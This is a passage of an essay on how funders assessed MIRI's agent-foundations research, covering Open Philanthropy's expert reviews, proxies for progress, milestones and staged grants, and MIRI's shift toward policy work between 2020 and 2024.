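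The following year Karnofsky put his doubts to Jaan Tallinn, in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of general AI, as telling other developers to listen to Yudkowsky even if it was annoying to admit he was right. Tallinn also wanted the institute to develop safety tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut an AI system down if it behaved unexpectedly. He conceded that it was hard to assess the value of such tools so far in advance, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

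Looks's remark was decent evidence that someone who built AI systems took Yudkowsky's warnings seriously, but it gave no evidence that any particular piece of research would help. A supporter had also picked out this endorsement, and donors couldn't tell from it how many other experts were unimpressed.

In his long 2012 critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky gave a lot of weight to the organisation itself, criticising its structure and personnel. He also saw poor grounds for its apparent belief that its people were unusually rational. This is a reasonable way to judge people whose main project nobody can test, because if they are as capable as they think, they should have succeeded at something where success is easier to see.

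Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's post and agreed with much of it, especially the complaints about the institute's past competence. Karnofsky counted this significantly in the institute's favour, because an organisation that recognises its problems is more likely to fix them. In a comment on the post, Muehlhauser added that the institute was already making comprehensive changes.

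An organisation's competence is easy to check, and it matters because a badly run one can waste money on a good idea. But a group can be well run and still pursue a bad idea. By 2016, Open Philanthropy's main reservation was about the value of MIRI's research, and better management could not resolve that.

### The 2016 review

Before making its first grant, Open Philanthropy tried to judge the mathematics directly. MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, including logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. The fifth, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about software that can reason about itself.

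Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to favour newer staff when choosing papers for the review, because it wanted to know whether another new researcher would contribute much. It also wanted to avoid older work that Paul Christiano, one of its advisers, might have helped to write. The review was therefore better suited to judging the value of MIRI's next hire than to judging the best work the programme could do.

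The foundation's four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. The foundation also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. MIRI had asked it to keep logical induction confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey assessed that result, after hearing a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and why it might matter for safety. Dewey, Karnofsky, the advisers and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, then met for a day to compare impressions.

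They concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce AI risks compared with other research the foundation might support. The second conclusion was more tentative, and some advisers thought versions of the agenda could be valuable if pursued well. Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The foundation summed up the advisers' view by comparing the five results to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

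The paper by Fallenstein and Kumar was the exception. It describes software for checking proofs about programs that themselves check proofs, and so on to any chosen depth. To avoid the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates, the method requires a stronger mathematical assumption for each extra level. The outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

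Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows why even this praise did little for MIRI's case. One of the foundation's advisers thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited" about it as safety research. This adviser expected advanced AI to rely on rules of thumb and use formal proof only occasionally. Although the paper had done best on difficulty, another adviser found it only about as promising as other safety research.

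The reviews of a second paper, on predicting computations whose results arrive after longer and longer delays, were much harsher. The reviewers disagreed widely about how hard the main results were to derive. One outside reviewer thought any competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write out a correct argument. This second reviewer also found important gaps in the proof. MIRI accepted that the proof was a bit lax, and Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's three authors, published clarifications.

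The third paper, *Inductive Coherence*, gave a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements while respecting the logical relations between them. An outside reviewer objected that someone who stopped the calculation early could not tell how close the answer was to its final value. The objection was perceptive, since Garrabrant and colleagues later proved that logical induction has a similar limitation. An adviser pointed out that a system could meet the paper's definition and still be certain of things it had not proved, as long as it eventually corrected itself.

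The same adviser preferred research like a recent correction to Q-learning, a common method of training AI by reward that tends to overestimate how much reward an action will bring. In his published reply, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) agreed that such research was worthwhile, but he thought machine-learning researchers would do it anyway, so MIRI could add more elsewhere. Judging a paper's quality doesn't settle this kind of disagreement about what MIRI should work on.

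### What difficulty measures

The foundation asked outside reviewers how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results. Yudkowsky had argued before the review that this was close to the wrong question. He expected any technique that engineers could use in a safe AI system to have a very simple core, explainable in about three paragraphs. He predicted that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He thought a difficult proof usually meant that MIRI was still confused.

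If Yudkowsky was right, a funder who rewards difficulty may be rewarding confusion. But a group with no good ideas would also produce simple results that look obvious. His argument is a good reason to ignore difficulty, but it offers funders no other way to judge progress.

Soares made a related point about the papers on delays and coherence, in the discussion of MIRI's autumn 2016 fundraising appeal. He agreed that both were technically unimpressive and said the proof in the first had taken less than a week. He was impressed by Scott Garrabrant's earlier observation that a good reasoner needs both to respect logical relations and to learn from statistical patterns, and that the obvious method for each interferes with the other. That observation led to logical induction. The time needed to think of the question is much harder to estimate than the time needed for a proof. Soares had thought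 of the two papers as a single result, but the foundation reviewed them separately.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, the Oxford mathematician who donated to MIRI that year, thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair for this reason. He thought the work was plausibly as good as that of some of the most talented mathematics doctoral students at Oxford. One of the foundation's reviewers replied that they had cared about new theory as well as hard proofs. The published reviews support this. The first outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* spent most of the review asking whether the paper had defined the right thing.

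### A review that MIRI expected to go badly

Beckstead had asked Soares to predict the reviews in advance. Soares gave rough probabilities that an outside reviewer would call each paper bad, "meh" or good:

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | What the reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar on self-reference | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressive, and few people could have done it |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Competent but not very interesting |
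| Learning with unbounded delays | 35% | 57% | 8% | Easy to reproduce, with gaps in the proof |
| Vanessa Kosoy's draft on optimal predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |

These forecasts were quite good, although Soares had given the best-received paper only a 10 per cent chance of success and had not expected anyone to find serious flaws. More importantly, MIRI predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

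If both sides accept that prediction, an unfavourable review is very weak evidence against MIRI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder sees a 40 per cent chance that MIRI has made substantial progress, and that a reviewer would be unimpressed 85 per cent of the time if MIRI had made that progress and 95 per cent of the time if it hadn't. An unfavourable review should then lower the funder's estimate only to 37 per cent. Several such reviews might not lower it much further, because the reviewers could all lack the same background. A favourable review would raise the estimate to 67 per cent, so on these assumptions the exercise could help MIRI much more than it could hurt it.

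The foundation mentioned MIRI's prediction in its account of the grant but still gave the reviews weight. It said it had found no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing, such as talking at length with MIRI and other researchers. Beckstead had invited Soares to propose a better test if he thought the exercise was a waste of time. In his published reply, Soares predicted how the reviews would turn out and recommended a different paper, on whether agents that model each other can learn to predict each other, which he gave at least a 40 per cent chance of a good review. The foundation didn't include that paper in the exercise because it didn't meet other criteria.

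Lack of time also doesn't explain Dewey's doubts well, since he had spent 100 hours on the agenda and knew the field well. Soares blamed himself for much of this, because he had answered Dewey's questions about which specific failures the research would prevent instead of explaining that MIRI mostly didn't choose its problems that way. Partway through, Dewey wrote down what he thought MIRI believed, and Soares found many misunderstandings. Christiano, the most experienced adviser, was relatively optimistic, which gives some support to MIRI's claim that context mattered.

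Gregory Lewis, a critic in the same discussion, thought it much more likely that the research was poor or misdirected than that someone like Dewey couldn't follow the case for it. He said MIRI's explanation made it sound "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". This seems too harsh, because mathematicians often struggle to explain why a problem matters before they have solved it. But MIRI was asking the public for money at the time, and if a sceptic as well informed as Dewey couldn't evaluate the work after 100 hours, ordinary donors could hardly have done so.

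Lewis also bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that the foundation's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. Lewis lost, and the money went to MIRI. The bet was a good way to hold him to his opinion, but it tested only whether one funder would change its mind.

### One outstanding reviewer

In 2017 Dewey wrote that he wasn't sure how many strong advocates among AI researchers it would take to persuade him. Later that year the foundation changed its mind to some extent and more than doubled its yearly support for MIRI, largely because of one AI researcher's very positive review of logical induction.

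Open Philanthropy said it took this reviewer so seriously because they were interested in AI safety, and because at least one of the foundation's close advisers and machine-learning researchers generally considered them outstanding. The foundation had never found anyone else with similar qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

A funder who consults enough experts will probably find one who loves the work, even if it is mediocre. If each expert has a 5 per cent chance of loving it, a funder who consults 15 independently has a 54 per cent chance of finding at least one who does. The foundation had already consulted 12 people in 2016, so it had some reason to discount the enthusiasm of the thirteenth. A reviewer interested in AI safety is also better informed about MIRI's aims but perhaps more sympathetic to them.

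The new reviewer, however, had read logical induction, a much better result that the outside reviewers of 2016 never saw. Their lukewarm opinions of other papers therefore don't offset the new reviewer's strong opinion of this one. One expert's enthusiasm may also be more informative than another's boredom, because a reader can be bored by a paper without understanding it.

How much the 2017 review should count depends on its reasons, which the foundation has not published. When asked in 2018, the foundation said it didn't have permission to share the reviewer's name or reasoning. Most of the 2016 reviews of the completed papers are public, so anyone can judge whether their criticisms are fair. To rely on the 2017 review, other donors had to trust both the foundation's judgement of the reviewer and the reviewer's judgement of MIRI.

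### Published output

Counting an organisation's publications takes less expertise than judging them, but it is also less useful. Larks's yearly review tried to judge each organisation's research over the year and compare it with the organisation's budget. Larks likened this to GiveWell's work on global health charities and to an analyst's work advising investors. The review was valuable to small donors because hardly anyone else was reading the papers on their behalf.

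The comparison becomes unreliable when an organisation stops publishing. Suppose a group spends $2 million in a year, gets ten results and publishes all of them. Two years later it spends $4 million, gets 20 results and publishes four. It is as productive as before, but its published output has fallen from five results per million dollars to one. Donors would see the same fall if the group had become less productive. Larks's decision to stop giving to MIRI was reasonable because this measure no longer worked.

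Even open research is hard to measure fairly by counting papers. MIRI released only ten papers directly related to its research agendas between January 2015 and March 2016, and some mattered far more than others. When a reader asked about its publication record in 2016, MIRI answered that a nonprofit could do work that suited neither companies nor universities, and that copying academia's pressure to publish would defeat the purpose. MIRI still wanted to publish more in leading venues, and it expected logical induction to interest academics as well as be useful for safety. It had no such hopes for Kosoy's draft, which a donor counting papers would have missed, but it still considered the draft useful.

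People also tend to count whatever is easiest to find. The reader who complained about MIRI's 2024 funding update had followed its links and found two governance papers and four media appearances by Yudkowsky. The website listed only selected items, though MIRI conceded that its total output was still quite small.

Larks's reviews have ended, and later surveys have a different purpose. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* is not mainly meant to direct donations. A later edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), organises about 800 links, but its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and say they specialise in almost none of the subjects. Two hours is enough to find out who is working on a problem, but it is unlikely to settle questions that Dewey could not settle in 100 hours.

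### Grantmakers' judgement

Donors who don't want to judge research themselves can give to a fund and let its managers choose. The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, gave MIRI an unrestricted $50,000 grant in its first round of 2019. According to the fund's *April 2019* (2019), its members chose 21 grants worth $875,150 through a mix of independent voting and discussion.

The member who was most excited about a grant generally wrote the explanation for it. The explanations are therefore useful for learning the best case for each recipient, but a poor guide to how the members as a group compared recipients. An organisation that every member liked a little might get a less enthusiastic explanation than one that a single member loved.

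The size of the grant is a little more informative, because it shows what the members were willing to give up. MIRI received the same amount as the research nonprofit Ought and a third of what CFAR received. But the fund's income also affected what it could give. An unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived during the round, and the fund reopened applications for two weeks to help spend it. The grant was less than 1 per cent of what MIRI spent that year, so the members can't have made it because they thought MIRI badly needed the money.

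The same round included $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student working towards a thesis on what he called "limited agent foundations". That grant was easier to judge afterwards than MIRI's $50,000, because it paid for one person to work on a stated subject, while MIRI could have spent its money on mathematics, software or rent.

Grantmakers may also rely on each other. If a fund gives to MIRI partly because Open Philanthropy has done so, and a donor then gives because both of them have, all three decisions may rest on one favourable review of the research, even though they look like separate endorsements.

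### Use by other researchers

A theory looks most promising when people with no stake in it find it useful. In 2016, Lewis looked for signs of such outside interest and found few. He noted that the people blogging about logical induction were already close to MIRI or had worked there. Soares replied that MIRI had never worked with one of them, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, though they were on good terms. Another blogger had been an unpaid intern at MIRI in 2013 and had occasionally tutored its staff.

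MIRI's less mathematical ideas spread further than its work on agent foundations. Stuart Russell made the alignment problem a central theme of his work, and researchers at his centre in Berkeley published papers on specifying what people want and building systems that accept correction. Dewey counted this difference against agent foundations.

Since then, some researchers, mostly theorists, have taken up the mathematics. A shorter version of the logical induction paper appeared at a peer-reviewed conference on reasoning and knowledge in 2017. In 2020 *The Journal of Philosophy* published a paper by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein on MIRI's decision theory. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer adapted the idea behind logical induction to decisions, one of the extensions MIRI had hoped for. Demski was at MIRI, but the other two were at Carnegie Mellon University.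 These papers are signs that other scholars found the work interesting, but they don't show that it has helped anyone build a safer system.

Citation counts are an easy but poor substitute for this kind of evidence, because they leave out most of what a funder would want to know. A paper that builds on a theorem adds as much to the count as one that mentions it in passing or explains why it is wrong. A total for MIRI would leave out any private research, which can't be cited, and would combine its mathematics with its widely discussed writing about the alignment problem, so the total could rise quickly even if nobody used its theorems.

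Heavy use of the theory by AI developers would have been the strongest sign that it applied to real systems. But Soares feared that MIRI's ideas might help people build dangerous AI sooner, in which case heavy use could also have meant that the research was doing harm.

The table gives rough judgements of how much each proxy could tell a funder about the five questions one might ask of a theorem.

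| Proxy | Is the proof correct? | Is the result new and deep? | Does the definition capture the concept? | Does it apply to real AI? | Does it make AI safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsements and general competence | Almost nothing | A little | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Panel of expert reviewers | A lot | Some | Some | Informed opinion only | Informed opinion only |
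| One outstanding reviewer | Some | A lot | Some | Informed opinion only | Informed opinion only |
| Amount of published work | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Grantmakers' judgement | Almost nothing | A little | A little | Opinion, often second-hand | Opinion, often second-hand |
| Use by other researchers | Some | A lot | Some | A lot, if engineers use it | A little, and it may signal harm |

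## Milestones and exit criteria

A sign of progress is more useful to a funder who has decided beforehand what to do if it never appears. A grant agreement can set this out with milestones, exit criteria or both. A milestone is a result that a project should reach by an agreed date. An exit criterion is a condition under which the funder will stop paying. Missing a milestone may lead only to a conversation, and a funder may have good reason to stop paying for a project that has met every milestone, for instance if another team has already solved the problem.

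### Why both are hard to write for theory

Some of the properties that researchers wanted in a solution to logical uncertainty are incompatible. If a donor had chosen two of them as a milestone for MIRI, MIRI might have missed it however good its research was, even though proving the milestone impossible would have been a real advance.

The most valuable result may also be a better question, such as the one that led to logical induction, and no grant applicant can promise to think of one.

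Deadlines create a different problem, because researchers who must deliver a theorem by a set date have a reason to choose one they already know how to prove. The proof in MIRI's paper on unbounded delays took less than a week, and it would have met a requirement for "one new theorem."

Exit criteria are even harder to set, because a donor would expect three years without a result from a bad team, but also from a good team with a hard problem. If the donor stops funding after three such years, both teams are cut off, but if the donor requires only "progress" and lets the team judge it, the funding will probably never stop.

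### The conditions of 2016 and what became of them

The nearest thing to an exit criterion in MIRI's funding was a paragraph in the foundation's account of its first grant. Open Philanthropy thought it would probably renew after one year, because its main doubts would take longer to resolve and regular support would help MIRI to plan. After two years it expected to reassess MIRI in more depth. Renewal at that point would "likely" require at least one of these:

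- a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the relevance of agent foundations
- impressive results from MIRI's newer agenda on machine learning
- new positive impact of some other kind

These were sensible requests. They gave MIRI time and made the foundation's doubts clear. But they included no threshold and did not specify who would judge whether they had been met, and the last was so broad that a successful training workshop could meet it. Such a workshop would not have met the standard given elsewhere in the same account, where the foundation thought it would probably not keep renewing its support for more than two or three years without a stronger case that MIRI's *research* was valuable.

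| Condition | 2017 grant | 2019 and 2020 grants |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger, easier-to-evaluate case for relevance | Partly met, by one expert's unpublished review of logical induction | Left open: the foundation saw the pros and cons much as before |
| Impressive machine-learning results | Not among the main reasons given | Left open |
| New impact of another kind | Not among the main reasons given | Left open |

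The 2017 grant came before the two-year reassessment due in 2018, and it committed the foundation to three years of funding, until 2020. The foundation also changed its test, from requiring a stronger case for the research's relevance to requiring a "nontrivial chance" of great value. It could not share the reasons behind the review, so the case was hardly easier for anyone else to evaluate.

From 2019 a committee set the grant amounts by averaging its members' votes, and the foundation did not mention the 2016 conditions in its short explanations. MIRI may well have met one of them. By the 2020 grant it had helped to run 16 workshops for programmers, and its researchers had co-written an influential paper on learned optimisation. The foundation broke no promise by renewing, because it had written only "likely". But other donors would have learned a good deal if it had added two sentences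 in 2019 on which condition MIRI had met and how.

The conditions were hard to apply to general support because they mostly concerned particular research, while the money went to the whole institute. By 2020 MIRI's main programme was neither agent foundations nor the 2016 machine-learning agenda, so a reviewer who applied the conditions strictly would have been assessing the wrong work. The anonymous gift of 2021 had firm dates but no conditions about results.

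### What MIRI said would make it stop

MIRI seems never to have said publicly, in advance, what result or date would lead it to drop agent foundations. When it set funding targets in 2015, it promised to hire researchers but did not promise results. When it forecast its progress in 2017, it did not say what score would make it give up. Donors therefore had no earlier standard for judging MIRI's decision when it began to pull back in late 2020.

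MIRI could easily have set a milestone with an exit criterion. For example, it might have written in 2014: "By the end of 2017 we expect to have a definition of naturalized induction that passes our own test cases. If we don't, we will publish our reasons for continuing, or stop." Donors could then have relied on MIRI's own verdict without following the mathematics. This depends on MIRI's honesty, but MIRI did tell the public that its main programme had "largely failed", so it would probably have reported a missed target too.

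### Evidence on patience

Economists have studied whether the threat of losing money discourages people from trying new things. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, modelled a worker who, in each of two periods, can shirk, use a familiar method or try a new one. Say the familiar method works with probability *p*. The new one has a lower expected chance of working, *q*, but a single success would raise that chance to *s*, which is higher than *p*. Someone who tries the new method, keeps it if it works and otherwise goes back to the familiar one can expect *q* + *qs* + (1 − *q*)*p* successes. Using the familiar method twice gives 2*p*. Ignoring differences in effort, the new method is worth trying when

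*q* ≥ *p* ÷ (1 + *s* − *p*).

Suppose the familiar method works half the time, and the new one is equally likely to be useless or to work 80 per cent of the time. Then *q* is 40 per cent and *s* is 80 per cent. Trying the new method gives 1.02 expected successes and the familiar one gives 1.00, so the new method is barely worth trying, even though the first attempt will probably fail.

If a funder stops paying after a first-period failure, exploring the new method gives 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.72 expected successes, and the familiar method gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A sensible researcher would then switch to the familiar method, although the new one was the better choice without the funder's rule.

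Manso concluded that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure, or even rewards it, and pays well for long-run success. Under such a contract, someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. The threat of dismissal discourages shirking but also pushes people towards familiar methods. Commitment to a long-term contract and timely feedback are essential. These results support patience from MIRI's donors, but Manso assumes that everyone can see at the end of each period whether the method worked, and nobody could see this for agent foundations.

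A case from biology shows the same tension. In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. The NIH funded the application anyway, and Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third project. It worked within four years and later won him a share of a Nobel Prize. He has said he would have lost his NIH funding if he had not gotten strong data in time.

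*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested whether more forgiving funding terms lead more scientists to gamble like this. It compared 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. HHMI typically supported people for five years at a time, let them change projects freely and gave anyone it dropped two more years of funding. The prize winners depended mainly on NIH grants for specified projects, which typically lasted three to five years. Excluding scientists with no good match in the other group left 69 HHMI investigators and 348 prize winners, and the study weighted the prize winners to resemble the HHMI group before appointment.

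In the preferred estimate, HHMI support raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent and output of papers among the most cited 1 per cent by about 97 per cent. HHMI investigators also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, as you'd expect from people taking bigger risks. Their output began to diverge from the comparison group's only four or five years after appointment, later than most milestones would allow.

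HHMI ended the appointments of about 16 per cent of its scientists at the first review and 28 per cent of the remainder at the second. A scientist's recent achievements made no clear difference to the first decision but a significant one to the second. Open Philanthropy's 2016 plan looked similar on paper, with an easy first renewal and a stricter review later, but in MIRI's case the stricter review never visibly took place.

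There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. HHMI chose its investigators, and matching on past records can't rule out that its judges were good at spotting people about to do great work. HHMI also gave them a lot of money, and per dollar they published no more papers than scientists with NIH funding. Azoulay and colleagues warned that the scheme might be hard to extend beyond exceptional scientists. For MIRI's donors, the biggest difference is that biologists can run experiments. Long grants may work better for people who find out every few months whether an idea was wrong.

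### The Alignment Project: paying in arrears

Two recent British programmes fund theory on much more explicit terms than MIRI's donors used. One is the Alignment Project, led by the government's UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and funded by governments, companies and philanthropists. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The fields include mathematics and learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from data. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives the first-round total as a little over £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

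Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first described their deliverables and timeline. Shortlisted applicants then spent about four weeks improving their plans with an expert sponsor, and a separate panel judged the result. This arrangement is useful for theory because an expert can object to a bad milestone before it enters a contract.

Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), grantees receive their money monthly in arrears, provided they submit reports on their milestones. Payment depends on the report, so a team doesn't necessarily lose a month's money when a proof fails. But if a team can't finish and has no valid reasons, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. The funders state no preference between theory and experiment, and they accept research papers as deliverables. Most projects should last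 six to 24 months.

These terms protect public money well, but they are close to the opposite of HHMI's. A small institute, unlike a university, might struggle to pay salaries while it waits for reimbursement. The terms are also better suited to a theorist who knows what to prove than to one who is still looking for the question. Grantees cannot count on a second grant to finish their work. UK AISI planned to open another round in summer 2026 but later announced that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

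### Safeguarded AI: funding in phases

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research, has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme originally aimed to use mathematical models and proofs to limit the chance of harm from powerful AI. The first call for theorists, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered up to £3.5 million for 10 to 16 projects. The projects would develop a common mathematical language for describing parts of the world, stating safety requirements and checking proofs about them.

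ARIA let applicants write their own success criteria, such as proving three stated properties of some construction. At least some criteria had to be precise enough that a proof-checking program could, in principle, read them. Applicants also had to say when they expected to settle the question if the answer was positive. A team that discovered it had chosen the wrong problem could change course after discussing the change with the programme director. This flexibility suits research in which the best result may be a new question.

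Twice a year, ARIA would survey the teams confidentially about how collaborative the others were and whether they were using one another's work. ARIA wanted this to approximate each team's Shapley value, a game theory measure of the average amount that a member adds to a group's result, taken over all the orders in which the members could have joined. A team whose theorem is useless alone but essential to two other teams would get credit for it. But all the respondents belong to the same programme, and if its basic approach is wrong, they may still find each other's work very useful. ARIA therefore also meant to ask whether anyone outside the programme was excited by it.

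ARIA planned a second phase, with an estimated budget of £1.9 million, in which the first teams would have to compete with newcomers. In *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA scheduled the theorists to hand over a full specification in September 2026, because software engineers needed it to build the tools.

The same document set out the programme's largest staged award, for machine learning. Up to five teams would share £1 million for three and a half months of planning. One organisation would then get £18 million, though ARIA warned that it might choose nobody. ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explained that AI had improved faster than expected, so many of the capabilities that the £18 million was meant to produce now seemed likely to arrive anyway. He had already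 thought it more likely than not that no team would win.

Staging worked here because ARIA had committed no more than £1 million to planning and could move the other £18 million elsewhere, though some of the loss fell on teams that had spent months on their applications. The reason for stopping was unrelated to anyone's performance, so no milestone would have revealed it. Funders of theory could also stage their grants and add an exit criterion based on whether the result is still worth having.

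The programme continues in a different form. In May 2026 Nora Ammann, who had by then succeeded Dalrymple as director, reported in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million had gone to the mathematical tools, that this part was fully funded and that the programme would end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the theorists' and toolmakers' contracts did not change, but a planned second phase of applications in physical systems did not go ahead. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. ARIA takes proposals on a rolling basis for software with machine-checked proofs of its security. Funded teams work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks what they build, which is a far better feedback loop than the original theory had.

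### A staged grant for a theory project

Suppose a donor wants to fund three mathematicians to work on naturalized induction, the problem of how a predictor can reason about a world that contains it. All the figures here are invented. The donor offers up to $3 million over six years:

| Stage | Payment | Review | Evidence sought | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–2 | $800,000 | Month 21 | A precise version of the problem, cases where known definitions fail, and a list of abandoned ideas with reasons | Two of three reviewers can't name anything the team has made clearer |
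| Years 3–4 | $1,000,000 | Month 45 | A definition with theorems, or a proof that the problem has no solution as stated, and a written case for its relevance to real AI | The team has neither, or two of three reviewers reject the case for relevance |
| Years 5–6 | $1,200,000 | Month 72 | A version that works in limited time, or use by researchers outside the team | The grant ends, and more money needs a new application |

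The team may change the problem at any time if it writes down why. If the donor stops funding early, the team gets another $200,000 to cover salaries while its members look for other work. The first review is deliberately easy, following HHMI's example. At the second review, a proof of impossibility counts as success.

Say the project has a 20 per cent chance of being sound, meaning that it would succeed if somebody paid for all six years. A sound project passes the first review 90 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent. An unsound one passes 60 per cent of the time and then 25 per cent. The chance of reaching the second stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 66 per cent, and the chance of reaching the third is 0.2 × 0.72 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 26.4 per cent. Adding the closing payments, the expected cost is

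$800,000 + 0.66 × $1,000,000 + 0.264 × $1,200,000 + 0.736 × $200,000 = $1,924,000.

Staging saves the donor about $1.1 million on average, or 36 per cent. But it also stops 28 per cent of sound projects, which cuts the chance of success from 20 per cent to 14.4 per cent. The average cost per success falls only from $15 million to about $13.4 million. A donor with plenty of money and no better project to fund might reasonably prefer to pay for all six years.

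The result depends heavily on how well the reviewers judge projects. Suppose that at the second review they can barely tell good work from bad, and pass 45 per cent of sound projects and 35 per cent of unsound ones. The donor still spends about $1.9 million on average, but the chance of success drops to 8.1 per cent and each success costs nearly $24 million. That is much worse than having no reviews. The calculation also leaves out the effect Manso described, in which researchers who fear the second review pick a safer problem from the start.

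Agent foundations would have been an awkward case for this grant. If the grant had begun in early 2014, its second review would have fallen in late 2017. MIRI could have presented logical induction, which easily meets the requirement for a definition with theorems. The case for relevance was much weaker, and reviewers who shared Daniel Dewey's doubts might have ended the grant for that reason. Reviewers who wanted to continue it would have had to explain why.

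A donor who funds in stages should therefore be willing to spend a lot on the reviews. In the example, replacing the poor second review with the good one raises the chance of success from 8 to 14 per cent while adding almost nothing to the cost of grants. Even an additional $100,000 for reviewers' time would be cheap. It might pay for several people to spend 100 hours each, as Dewey did on MIRI's agenda, though he was still unsure afterwards.

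## The retreat from 2020 to 2024: which beliefs changed

MIRI's own leaders, not its funders, ended its work on agent foundations, at the end of a retreat that took three and a half years. In December 2020 they gave up on a different research programme, and in 2023 they put policy and communications ahead of all research. They did not part with the agent foundations team until June 2024.

### December 2020: what had failed

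The work that had "largely failed" was the engineering-heavy programme of 2017, with which Soares and Yudkowsky had hoped to build AI without relying on gradient descent. A year before that judgement, MIRI still felt it was making "steady progress" on the programme, though the concrete results were disappointing. Then, because of the pandemic, many of its researchers moved to the countryside to live and work together. MIRI thought this made them quicker to test ideas and change course, and their biggest change was to abandon the 2017 programme.

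Soares wasn't sure why the programme had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might be very hard, or the underlying theory might be flawed. He and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory, and a few staff stayed on to try to rescue the work while others left or started new experiments. One reason for giving up was that Soares thought the research was moving too slowly, given how soon powerful AI might arrive. He thought people working to a deadline should drop slow projects for ones with a real chance of success.

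MIRI's decision to scale back the 2017 research was not a judgement on agent foundations. Its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), which reported the decision, also announced a paper by Andrew Critch extending Löb's theorem to reasoners with limited resources. MIRI was considering several plans for future research, such as housing many different approaches to alignment or committing to a single new one.

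After two years of searching, MIRI had found no research plan that its leaders believed in. In about 2022, a staff member described MIRI's two thresholds for judging ideas. An idea with "a tiny scrap of hope" deserved funding from somebody, and one with a significant amount of hope would become the whole organisation's focus. Several ideas met the lower threshold, but none met the higher one. In the meantime, MIRI was content to let its researchers follow their own interests. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI made no effort to expand it.

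### 2023: policy and communications first

Malo Bourgon became chief executive in autumn 2023 and explained the new strategy in January 2024. He said MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and more hopeful that governments might stop the race (MIRI, 2024).

OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected. The models made it seem more plausible that developers could build a world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. In autumn 2023 MIRI asked most of its researchers how many years away they thought artificial general intelligence was, meaning roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The median answer was 9 years, and one answer of 52 helped raise the mean to 14.6.

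Meanwhile, the public was more receptive than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 *TIME* magazine published an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warned publicly about AI. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

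MIRI was only a little more hopeful, though. Bourgon still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse. Until recently, MIRI had put much more hope in technical solutions, even though no one had made much progress on them, because it thought a worldwide agreement would be so hard to achieve.

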